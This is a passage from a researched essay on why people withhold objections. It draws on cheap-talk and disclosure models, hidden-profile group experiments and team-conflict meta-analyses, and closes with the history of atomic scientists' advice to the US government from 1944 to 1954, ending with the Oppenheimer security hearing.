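Two broad categories can survive, however. Suppose applicants call a project "weak" if its merit is below some cut *x* and "strong" if it is above. A funder who hears "weak" gives the average merit of weak projects, *x*/2, and one who hears "strong" gives (1 + *x*)/2. Applicants will keep to these words only if someone exactly at the cut likes both grants equally. Their ideal grant, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

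*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the two grants are 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant whose project has merit 0.25 wants a grant of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they admit that the project is weak, even though nobody could catch them lying.

A third category does not fit. By the same reasoning, each range must be 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore have a total length of more than 1.2, but merit only runs from 0 to 1.

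The table below gives the most informative outcome for several values of *b*. The funder's average loss would be zero if the funder knew every project's merit.

| Applicant's bias *b* | Most categories possible | Cuts | Funder's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.25 the cut reaches zero, and at that value or above the applicant can say nothing informative. The other rows show upper limits on the number of categories. According to a theorem in lecture notes from Columbia University, any smaller number is also possible, including a single category, in which the applicant's words mean nothing and the funder ignores them.

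When *b* is 0.1, "weak" covers less than a third of all projects and "strong" the rest, so criticism is more precise than praise. An applicant with grave doubts about a project of merit 0.35 calls it "strong", as does an applicant whose project has merit 0.95. This isn't quite a lie, because the funder knows how much the word covers, but the funder still cannot tell the two projects apart.

Applicants also lose from vagueness. The average grant is 0.5, the same as the average merit, so vagueness brings them no extra money overall, but it gives them grants that fit their projects badly. Their average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if they could bind themselves to report the exact truth. Even an applicant who sincerely wants to be believed may have no way to make that happen.

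The model leaves out fear. Its funder never gets angry, and its applicant cares only about the size of this grant. Fear can silence people even when both sides want the same thing (*b* is zero). Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's worry about an AGI dictatorship, yet they spent weeks afraid to tell him what they thought of his terms. Someone in that position has to weigh whether to speak up, as described earlier.

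The model also leaves out repeated dealings, which could make applicants more or less candid. A funder who compares last year's report with last year's results can stop believing applicants who oversell, which gives them a reason to be accurate. But a long relationship also gives the applicant more future income to lose by being candid. The model also assumes that the funder knows exactly how biased the applicant is. Altman's co-founders were unsure of his motives, so they could not have known how far to discount his views.

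### Silence about a test

Crawford and Sobel's model lets the applicant say anything, whereas a real applicant often has evidence, such as a test report, that they can hide but cannot easily fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of this situation to papers Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981.

Suppose laboratories' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every laboratory has taken the test, and each wants the regulator to think as well of it as possible. If nobody published a score, the regulator would assume each laboratory had scored the average, 50, so every laboratory that scored more than 50 would publish. The regulator would then assume the remaining laboratories averaged 25, so those that scored more than 25 would publish too. This would continue until every laboratory that scored above 0 had published.

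This argument fails if the regulator isn't sure that a test took place. Suppose half the laboratories never ran one. A silent laboratory may be untested or may be hiding a bad score, and the regulator's best guess at what it would score is about 41. (As a fraction of 100, the guess *t* satisfies *t*² + 2*t* = 1.) A laboratory that scored 35, or anything else below 41, does better by keeping quiet, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from those that never ran a test.

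Withheld objections usually work like the second case, because a quiet person may have no doubts, so silence does not look suspicious. A regulator can restore the first case by asking each laboratory directly whether it ran the test, as long as the laboratories won't lie.

### Facts that only one person has

In both of these models, one side knows everything that matters, but in a committee or a joint venture each person usually knows only some of it. The decision may then be a hidden profile.

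In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) give an example in which three people, X, Y and Z, must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally persuasive.

| Who | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
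| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A |

Everyone arrives preferring B. If they told one another everything, they would choose A.

Stasser and Titus predicted that an ordinary discussion would not lead the group to A, partly because a fact that several people know is more likely to come up. Suppose each person has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average the group will hear 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 facts for A. A's three-fact advantage disappears even though nobody has concealed anything. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which makes the group even less likely to choose A.

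To test the prediction, Stasser and Titus asked psychology students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. The students met in groups of four. In 18 groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the others, each member read about only two of A's eight good qualities, but the four members together had read about all eight. The researchers warned all the students that others in their group might have information they didn't.

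Among groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 other groups that reached a decision. Discussion did not correct the bias. When the researchers had distributed the facts to build agreement on B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. When they wrote down what they remembered, they recalled more of the winner's good points than before, though most had known these points from the start. The seven groups with partial descriptions that chose A each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A before the discussion.

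One weakness is that A was "best" only in the sense that it had more of the qualities other students had rated as desirable. A third of the students who read everything still preferred B or C before the discussion. To address this, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave every quality a rating and paid people to find the best option. Their groups still chose it less often than they would have by guessing.

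Many later experiments had the same result. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod statistically combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. In the 1985 experiment, they were between four and five times less likely.

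Lu and colleagues also examined which part of the discussion mattered, and Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report the two main correlations in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Decision quality had a large correlation, .56, with how fully members pooled the facts known to only one of them. It correlated only .25 with how much the discussion concentrated on those facts. Whether somebody mentions a fact at all seems to matter more than whether the group dwells on it. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch reached a compatible conclusion from 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, finding that teams that shared more information performed better.

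Nobody in these experiments had a reason to hide anything, so the experiments cannot explain why people withhold objections, but they do give some idea of what is lost when people do. If someone withholds a fact that only they know, its chance of coming up falls from 0.3, in the example above, to zero. If X, Y and Z each withheld their own unshared facts in favour of A, they would still choose B however long they talked.

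### Hearing the objection and ignoring it

Mentioning a fact is often not enough to change a decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates. Instead of holding a discussion, the participants then read the record of one that contained every relevant fact. They hardly ever solved the hidden profile. They had formed a preference from their own information and judged the new facts by it. According to a later calculation by Faulmüller and others, cited by Nicholson and colleagues, this habit alone would make almost half of all groups fail, even if their members exchanged everything they knew.

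Some employees therefore have reason to believe that speaking up is futile. A manager who has already settled on a plan may listen politely to an objection and sincerely underestimate its importance.

Knowing what other people prefer can do similar damage. In experiments that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some participants invented information about their fellow group members' preferences. Of these participants, 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those told nothing about preferences. The pattern held even when one of the invented preferences was for the right answer. In groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded when members discussed the options' qualities before stating their preferences, and 7% when they stated their preferences first. An investor who opens a meeting by saying which option they prefer may therefore make the decision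 worse, even without threatening anyone.

A withheld objection can do harm in this way too, by adding to the false appearance of agreement that Kuran described.

The evidence that visible disagreement improves group decisions is mixed. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied 135 groups of three and concluded that disagreement before the discussion improved decisions. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer. In 1985, Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help. In some of their groups, they gave half the members descriptions that favoured B and the other half descriptions that favoured C, hoping that the argument would bring out the merits of A. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups with a common leaning towards B. With 17 and 21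 groups, that difference could easily be chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit from disagreement.

### Terms that neither side prefers

Negotiators can also reach a bad agreement because they misread what the other side wants. Suppose a laboratory and a funder both want a project to last three years. The laboratory assumes the funder wants one year, to limit its spending. The funder assumes the laboratory wants one year, to be free for other work. They settle on two years, and each thinks it has won a concession.

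Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments in which people reached agreements of this kind when a better one for both sides was readily available. They called this the lose-lose effect and defined it by a mistaken belief about the other party's interests. A single honest sentence would have been enough in the example, but such a belief can persist through a lot of discussion. They also found that people sometimes accepted the worse terms after realising that their interests were compatible, so candour alone would not have improved those agreements.

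Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that negotiators who learned early what the other side wanted earned more than those who learned late. Many never noticed that they and the other side wanted the same thing on some issue.

Negotiators can share this kind of information and still keep their lowest price secret. The laboratory can say it prefers three years without revealing the smallest budget it would accept. Negotiators who hide all their wishes because they need to hide their lowest price miss a gain they could have had without giving anything up.

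In talks with his co-founders, Musk said he did not want absolute control of AGI. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, this assurance was cheap talk, so its effect depended on whether the co-founders believed him. Repeating it could not make it more credible, and only a binding limit in the company's rules could have replaced it.

### When open disagreement hurts

If unspoken objections damage decisions, teams that report more disagreement might be expected to perform better. On average they do slightly worse.

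Researchers divide conflict into several types. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and goals of the work. Relationship conflict is personal friction. Process conflict is about how to carry out the work, and status conflict is about who ranks above whom. Task conflict is the closest to voicing an objection, and for years many researchers expected it to help.

*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) found that teams with more task conflict, meaning disagreement about the work itself, tended to perform worse. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) added more than 80 newer studies, for a total of 116 studies and 8,880 groups, and found almost no relationship on average. The latest and largest meta-analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025), used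 268 samples of teams and found a negative relationship again, though a small one.

| Meta-analysis | Samples with data on task conflict | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 25 | −.23 |
| De Wit and colleagues | 95 | −.01 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 211 | −.09 |

A correlation of −.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The other kinds of conflict look much more harmful. Yuan and colleagues report correlations of −.28 for relationship conflict, −.33 for process conflict and −.38 for status conflict.

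The correlation between task conflict and team results also varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the true correlation lies between −.48 and .30, so disagreement about the work goes with clearly worse results in some teams and clearly better results in others.

De Wit and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both found that task conflict, or disagreement about the work, had a less favourable association with performance in samples where it tended to occur together with relationship conflict, or personal friction. People who are already on bad terms can easily take criticism of the plan as criticism of themselves. Brockman and Sutskever's email ran this risk because it mixed criticism of the plan with personal criticism.

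The relationship also depends on how researchers measure success. De Wit and colleagues found it more favourable for financial results or the quality of decisions than for overall performance. Yuan and colleagues likewise found it worst for general effectiveness at meeting goals. This makes sense if arguing takes time but catches mistakes. A team with a Friday deadline may suffer from an argument that would have been worth having before it chose what to deliver.

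*The paradox of team conflict revisited* found no noticeable difference between top management and other teams in how task conflict related to results. The relationship was worse in larger teams and in those that made products or delivered services. De Wit and colleagues had reported better results from task conflict in top management teams, which would be more encouraging for boards and founders, but they had far less data.

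These studies do not show that raising objections causes poor performance. Almost all of the evidence is correlational, and a failing team has more to argue about. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found that the negative relationship between conflict and performance was stronger when researchers measured both at the same time and when team members rated their own performance. People who are unhappy with their team may well rate it badly on everything.

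The questionnaires also measure how much disagreement members have experienced, rather than how candid they were. A team whose members all withhold their objections would report little task conflict, and so would a team with no objections. A correlation between conflict and performance cannot distinguish these teams, even though the one withholding objections could be about to make a serious mistake.

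Still, the meta-analyses count against the view that more disagreement is always better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2013), in *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict*, argue for studying how teams handle disagreement separately from how much they disagree, and find that the handling helps explain performance. The hidden-profile experiments also suggest that more disagreement isn't always better, because groups in them fail for lack of particular facts. A calm member can supply such a fact in one sentence, while members can argue at length without mentioning any of them.

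### From student groups to high-stakes talks

Most groups in hidden-profile experiments consist of people who have just met, have an hour or less, and will never see the outcome of their decision. Parties negotiating over a powerful technology have months, expert advisers and a great deal at stake.

Some of these differences matter less than one would expect. Money did not solve the problem for the groups that Lightle and colleagues studied, and seniority does not seem to solve it either. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons had high-level business executives look up information about job candidates for themselves and then discuss whom to choose. Like laboratory groups, the executives mentioned more of the facts they had in common than of those only one of them had found, though apparently for different reasons.

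In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a fictional crime. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues. But when some members had critical clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who already knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew. Business partners who have worked together for several years may therefore be better than students at bringing out awkward facts, at least while they remain on good terms.

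The largest difference between the experiments and real negotiations is that the experimenters give everyone the same goal. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question whether real groups are as cooperative as this research has assumed. A start-up and its investor both want a good decision, but each also wants a larger share of the company. People who also fear retaliation will deliberately hold back facts that the students simply forgot to mention. In this respect the experiments probably underestimate the problem.

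In another respect, the experiments exaggerate the harm of silence. In a hidden profile, the experimenter arranges the facts so that what each member knows points to the wrong answer. In a real decision, it may already point to the right one. Besides the example in the table above, Stasser and Titus give three in which every member would prefer A before anyone spoke. Similarly, an engineer's unspoken worry about a rocket does no harm if the rocket is safe. The gap between 83% and 18% therefore estimates the harm of silence when the missing facts would have reversed the decision. Nobody knows how many real decisions are like that, and the people making one usually can't tell until they have heard what the others know.

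## Atomic scientists and the United States government, 1944 to 1954

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb. He divided it into compartments and barred people in one from discussing their work with people in another. This made spying harder. It also gave Groves an advantage in any argument, because he had access to every compartment.

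### How long the monopoly would last

One such argument was about how soon another country would have the bomb. A government that expected its monopoly to last four years, rather than twenty, had good reason to start negotiating at once instead of treating the bomb as a lasting advantage.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists in charge of the government's wartime research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information, though not manufacturing or military details, and warned that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Groves's estimates varied, but from November 1945 he usually said that catching up would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

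*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the wrong estimate persisted. Groves based his confidence largely on the uranium supply. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust buying ore for the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's output, and he thought the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its remaining poor ore. He did not explain this reasoning because he regarded the effort to corner the market as a state secret. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard believed that the Soviet Union could get good ore. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the secrecy rules stifled them in late 1944 and early 1945, and Groves won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew.

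Bush and Conant put their estimate in writing to the cabinet secretary responsible, and Bush later testified that Groves had reported to a committee that Bush chaired. "Stifled" is therefore too strong a word for them. But the rules limited who else could hear them, so their objections could be lost when the secretary, who was elderly and about to retire, left office.

After the war, Groves settled on a forecast of twenty years for a Soviet bomb. By then everyone knew about the bomb, and scientists were saying in public that there was no "atomic secret" to keep. Project scientists had already warned officials of an arms race and an early Soviet bomb, notably in the Jeffries Report of November 1944 and the Franck Report of June 1945. Their forecasts were better than Groves's, but the public believed him because people expected him to know the most secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe also attribute President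 Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. At that stage, secrecy did harm mainly by making Groves seem better informed than his critics, and less by silencing them.

Secrecy also kept people from forming objections they would otherwise have had. In January 1946 American military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they could use 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The planners did not mention the shortage because they did not know about it, not because they were afraid to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained officially that they could not see intelligence that Groves held, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs there were.

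Opponents of secrecy were not always frank either. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, its account of how the project had worked. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost. Szilard and other critics of military secrecy complained that the report revealed too much. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the critics did this to discredit the army's management and win civilian control of atomic energy.

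### Audiences with presidents

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his objections in person to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to President Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on international control. His meeting with Roosevelt mainly led the president to think Bohr might be a security risk, though Bohr left believing he had made a good impression.

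Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections later with confidants. In his meeting with Bohr, Roosevelt, the more powerful of the two, withheld an objection, so Bohr could not answer it. Churchill reacted more harshly, and wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, met Truman in October 1945. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" who had wrung his hands and said they had blood on them. Oppenheimer's frankness about his feelings led Truman to keep him away from policymaking from then on.

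In September 1945, just before retiring, Stimson presented the Cabinet with a memorandum proposing an agreement with the Soviet Union on atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that retirement may have helped change his mind, since the proposal could give him a legacy at little personal risk. He also depended less on the people he was addressing. But he explained the idea badly, and some of those present thought he wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets.

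### The plan for international control

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the new weapon. The United States needed a proposal, and Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee sought technical advice from a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) lists Bush, Conant and Groves as members of the committee and Oppenheimer as a member of the board. Groves had tried to have his own technical advisers appointed instead.

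The consultants' report, published in March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The consultants did not think inspectors could police national programmes. If the authority alone could legally mine uranium, any national mine would itself be a warning. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

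Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and wrote most of the report. Few of them could challenge him on technical points, which was a weakness of the board. The plan relied partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that it would not explode. The consultants admitted in the report that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process, but they still relied heavily on denaturing. Within weeks, Groves and some scientists were correctly calling it impractical.

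The report was also vague about what would happen to existing American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted the United Nations to keep them. The vagueness kept the supporters united but postponed an argument they would eventually need to have.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal and gave him power to change it. Baruch was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, but he and the friends he appointed as advisers knew little about atomic energy. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch's plan in June 1946 with his own.

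| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Owned and run by the international authority | Left to private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| First steps | The authority takes over materials and plants in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | All bombs destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Reliance mainly on early warning and cooperation | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

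Some of Baruch's changes met open criticism. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war even if it vetoed a United Nations resolution. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same point that September. He added that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start. But Baruch had by then told the public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

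### What Oppenheimer told Baruch's team

On 5 April 1946, after Baruch's appointment but before he announced his plan, Oppenheimer discussed the report at Baruch's home. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, took notes. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", but he favoured making an honourable proposal to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate.

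Oppenheimer, the report's main author, thought the Soviet Union might have to change its system before it could accept the plan. In public, the consultants described their work as "a place to begin" rather than a final plan. Readers of that phrase would expect further work on the details, but would not guess that Oppenheimer had such a serious doubt.

The memorandum is weaker evidence of duplicity than it may seem. Hancock was summarising a conversation, and he disagreed with part of what he heard. The word "present" also matters, because Oppenheimer may have hoped that the offer would help to change the Soviet system. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the people who wrote the report sincerely believed their plan could work. Oppenheimer told the people who were about to decide about his objection. If he withheld it from anyone, it was from the public, and there is a respectable reason for doing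 so, since a government that announces it expects a refusal makes its offer look like a trick.

Baruch's team now knew that the Soviets would find the original plan hard to accept, yet they made the terms harsher. This also spoiled Oppenheimer's test, because a refusal shows that a government is unwilling to cooperate only if a willing one would probably have accepted. Suppose the Americans thought there was an even chance that the Soviets were willing, and that a willing government would accept the original terms half the time, while an unwilling one would always refuse. A refusal would lower the probability that the Soviets were willing from 0.5 to about 0.33. If the terms were so harsh that a willing government would accept them only one time in ten, a refusal would lower it only to about 0.47, so the Americans would learn almost nothing.

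By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both sides had moved from doubt to strategic concealment, and neither was really testing the other. The American government had given up hope of agreement and kept talking for propaganda, and the Soviets were doing much the same while trying to learn about the American programme. In December the Commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

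In 1947 Oppenheimer privately asked Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to take the United States out of the talks. He published his criticism in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer accepted that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but he also criticised the Americans for not approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, and for preaching openness while guarding their own secrets. Baruch had left the job by then, so the criticism came too late to affect his negotiations.

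### Could candour have saved the plan?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think better-informed and more open policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They point to Stalin, who had committed to a Soviet bomb by August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

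They also identify a problem that honesty would not solve. The United States would feel safe only if it could inspect enough of the Soviet Union to find a hidden bomb programme. Inspection on that scale would expose Soviet military weaknesses to a country that already had the bomb. The order of steps posed a similar problem, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be vulnerable to the other if the agreement broke down halfway.

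The argument is convincing, although "overdetermined" may be slightly too strong. Stalin's determination and the inspection problem each look sufficient to prevent an agreement, but muddled American policymaking does not. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so their most important cause is among the hardest to check.

Frankness might have made American officials more willing to seek a deal. Many did not fear an arms race because they expected to stay far ahead in it, and Groves's estimate encouraged them. If Truman had believed Bush and Conant's estimate of four years, he would have had a stronger reason to seek a deal and perhaps to appoint someone who wanted one more than Baruch did. But a deal would still have required a different Soviet government. Frankness would more likely have helped the United States prepare for the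 Soviet test of 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

### The committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the scientists were in a better position to object. Oppenheimer now chaired the General Advisory Committee, the official panel of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission, an American agency separate from the United Nations body with a similar name, had taken over the bomb programme from the army. A few weeks after the Soviet test, it asked the committee whether the United States should commit major resources to a hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb.

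The committee advised against a crash programme. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a short online history, lists technical, strategic, political and moral grounds for the advice. Enrico Fermi, a physicist on the committee, later testified that he had thought the world should try to outlaw the weapon "before it was born". Supporters of the bomb, including the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss, lobbied privately against the advice. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

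The committee's advice was close to what one would want. The government had asked for its opinion, and the committee gave an unwelcome one in writing before the decision. The government rejected the advice, which is a risk with any objection. The lobbying is harder to defend than the decision, because the committee could not answer arguments made in its absence.

Whether Truman was right is still a difficult question. One argument for the hydrogen bomb programme was that the Soviets would try to build the weapon whatever the Americans did. Bush agreed in 1954 that they would, but he thought American progress affected how fast they could succeed. He also thought the weapon was worth more to the Soviets than to the Americans. The United States already had 500-kiloton fission bombs and few targets that needed anything larger, whereas the Soviets could aim at New York and Chicago.

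Oppenheimer's objection to the hydrogen bomb weakened after a new design emerged in 1951, which he later testified was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". His testimony suggests that his technical doubts about the earlier design had been real, but also that his moral doubts were easier to set aside than the committee's advice implied.

According to a 1954 essay, *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, but Gordon Dean, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to let him. Several other members who had opposed the hydrogen bomb programme also stayed on to advise it. Hirschman's choice between exit (leaving) and voice (objecting) leaves out the awkward position of someone who has objected, lost and agreed to help.

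In 1952 Bush tried once more, going directly to the Secretary of State to ask him to delay the first full test of the new weapon, due in November, but the test went ahead. Bush thought it wrong to present a newly elected president with a completed test. He also wanted to offer the Soviets an agreement to end testing, which he believed would need no outside policing because each side could detect the other's explosions.

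### The charges against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The following month President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Strauss, by then chairman of the Commission, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, gave Oppenheimer a day to choose between quietly ending his contract as a consultant and contesting the charges. He contested them because he thought leaving would amount to admitting he was unworthy.

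Richard Polenberg (2002), in his edition of the transcript of the hearing that followed, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, argues that the administration acted less because it believed Oppenheimer was dangerous than because it feared Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was making his name by accusing officials of protecting communists. If McCarthy had found Borden's letter first, he could have accused Eisenhower of protecting a communist.

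Oppenheimer's hearing lasted about four weeks in April and May 1954, before a board of Gordon Gray, Thomas Morgan and Ward Evans. His lawyers could call any witnesses they liked, but they could not see many of the documents that the board had spent a week reading. Some of these documents first appeared during cross-examination. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone throughout.

Nichols's letter of charges listed Oppenheimer's communist associations, most of them from before the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Bush objected to the hydrogen bomb charge when he testified on 23 April. He told the board that Oppenheimer was being "pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them". Gray pointed out that other charges had nothing to do with opinions. Bush agreed, and said the board should have tried the case on those. He thought it should have sent the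 letter back for redrafting before hearing any witnesses. Morgan suggested that this would have meant prejudging the case. Bush replied that no board should consider whether strong opinions disqualified a man from serving his country, and that the board could try him if it wanted to try such a case.

Few witnesses speak to a tribunal as Bush did. He was president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation, and had little to fear from the board. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, who had a client to protect, interrupted to praise Bush's forthright character and to make clear that Oppenheimer's side did not think the board should have refused to serve.

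### The majority's reasons

All three board members found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but Gray and Morgan voted against restoring his clearance. Garrison summarised their four reasons in his reply. They thought Oppenheimer had seriously disregarded security requirements and was too easily influenced, found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing", and thought he had lacked candour in some of his testimony.

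The third reason alarmed scientists. The board had unanimously rejected the specific allegations about the bomb. Oppenheimer had not urged other scientists to stay away from the programme, and he had circulated the committee's report on the Commission's own orders. The majority instead blamed him for a lack of "enthusiastic support", which they believed would have started the work sooner. They also complained that, after Truman's decision, he had not let other scientists know he had abandoned his earlier position.

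If Oppenheimer still had doubts in 1950, he could have met the majority's standard only by pretending that he didn't. Garrison asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later judge how enthusiastic the scientist had been about the government's programme.

Still, there was a real case against Oppenheimer. He admitted that during the war he had told a security officer a "cock-and-bull story" about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and had protected the friend involved, Haakon Chevalier, by refusing to name him. He told the board that he wished he could explain better why he had "falsified and fabricated". He had also visited Chevalier in Paris on his most recent trip to Europe. This conduct would have worried many security officers even if he had strongly supported the hydrogen bomb. Teller's testimony was more guarded than the board's findings. *The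 Oppenheimer Affair* quotes him as saying that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

Evans, who dissented, answered most of this. He pointed out that the Commission had known practically the same derogatory information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer had since acquired better judgement and fewer communist friends. He disliked the visit to Chevalier but would not condemn a man for it. He thought Oppenheimer had told one lie rather than the "tissue of lies" that Oppenheimer himself had described. Oppenheimer had also said that he had not heard from the chemist Glenn Seaborg, when he had received a letter. Evans believed he had forgotten it, since he must have known that the government had a copy.

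In his recommendation of 12 June, Nichols dropped the charges about the hydrogen bomb and emphasised doubts about Oppenheimer's truthfulness and his friendship with Chevalier. The majority's fourth reason had also concerned his truthfulness, but Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw the new version of the case and could not reply to it. On 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire, the Commission ruled against him, with only the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting. Strauss wrote that there was proof of "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character.

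### Was it punishment for the advice?

Employers accused of retaliation can nearly always give another reason for what they did, as in the recent disputes over dismissals at AI companies. One way to judge that reason is to look at how the employer treated people who objected but had not done what the employer cites, and people who had done it but never objected.

Conant, Fermi and other members of the 1949 committee had also opposed the crash programme. They testified for Oppenheimer in 1954, and the government held no hearings against them over their advice, so opposing the bomb was not enough to bring on a hearing. The Commission had known nearly all of Oppenheimer's past in 1947 and still let him keep his clearance. Losing it took both his past and his advice, but because McCarthy also rose to power between 1947 and 1954, it is impossible to say exactly how much of the difference between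 the two outcomes came from the advice.

The handling of the case is stronger evidence that Oppenheimer's advice counted against him. Nichols listed the advice among the charges, and two of the three board members relied on Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb after rejecting every specific allegation about it. The Commission's chairman had lobbied against the 1949 report and, according to the online history, Oppenheimer had once humiliated him in public testimony. Given that history, the chairman should not have been deciding the case. Most likely, Oppenheimer's past made him vulnerable, and people used it against him because of his advice.

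The physicist Isidor Rabi, another witness, pointed out that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and that officials who did not want to consult him could simply stop. If the government had dealt with its distrust of him this way, it would not have needed to give a reason and would have frightened fewer people.

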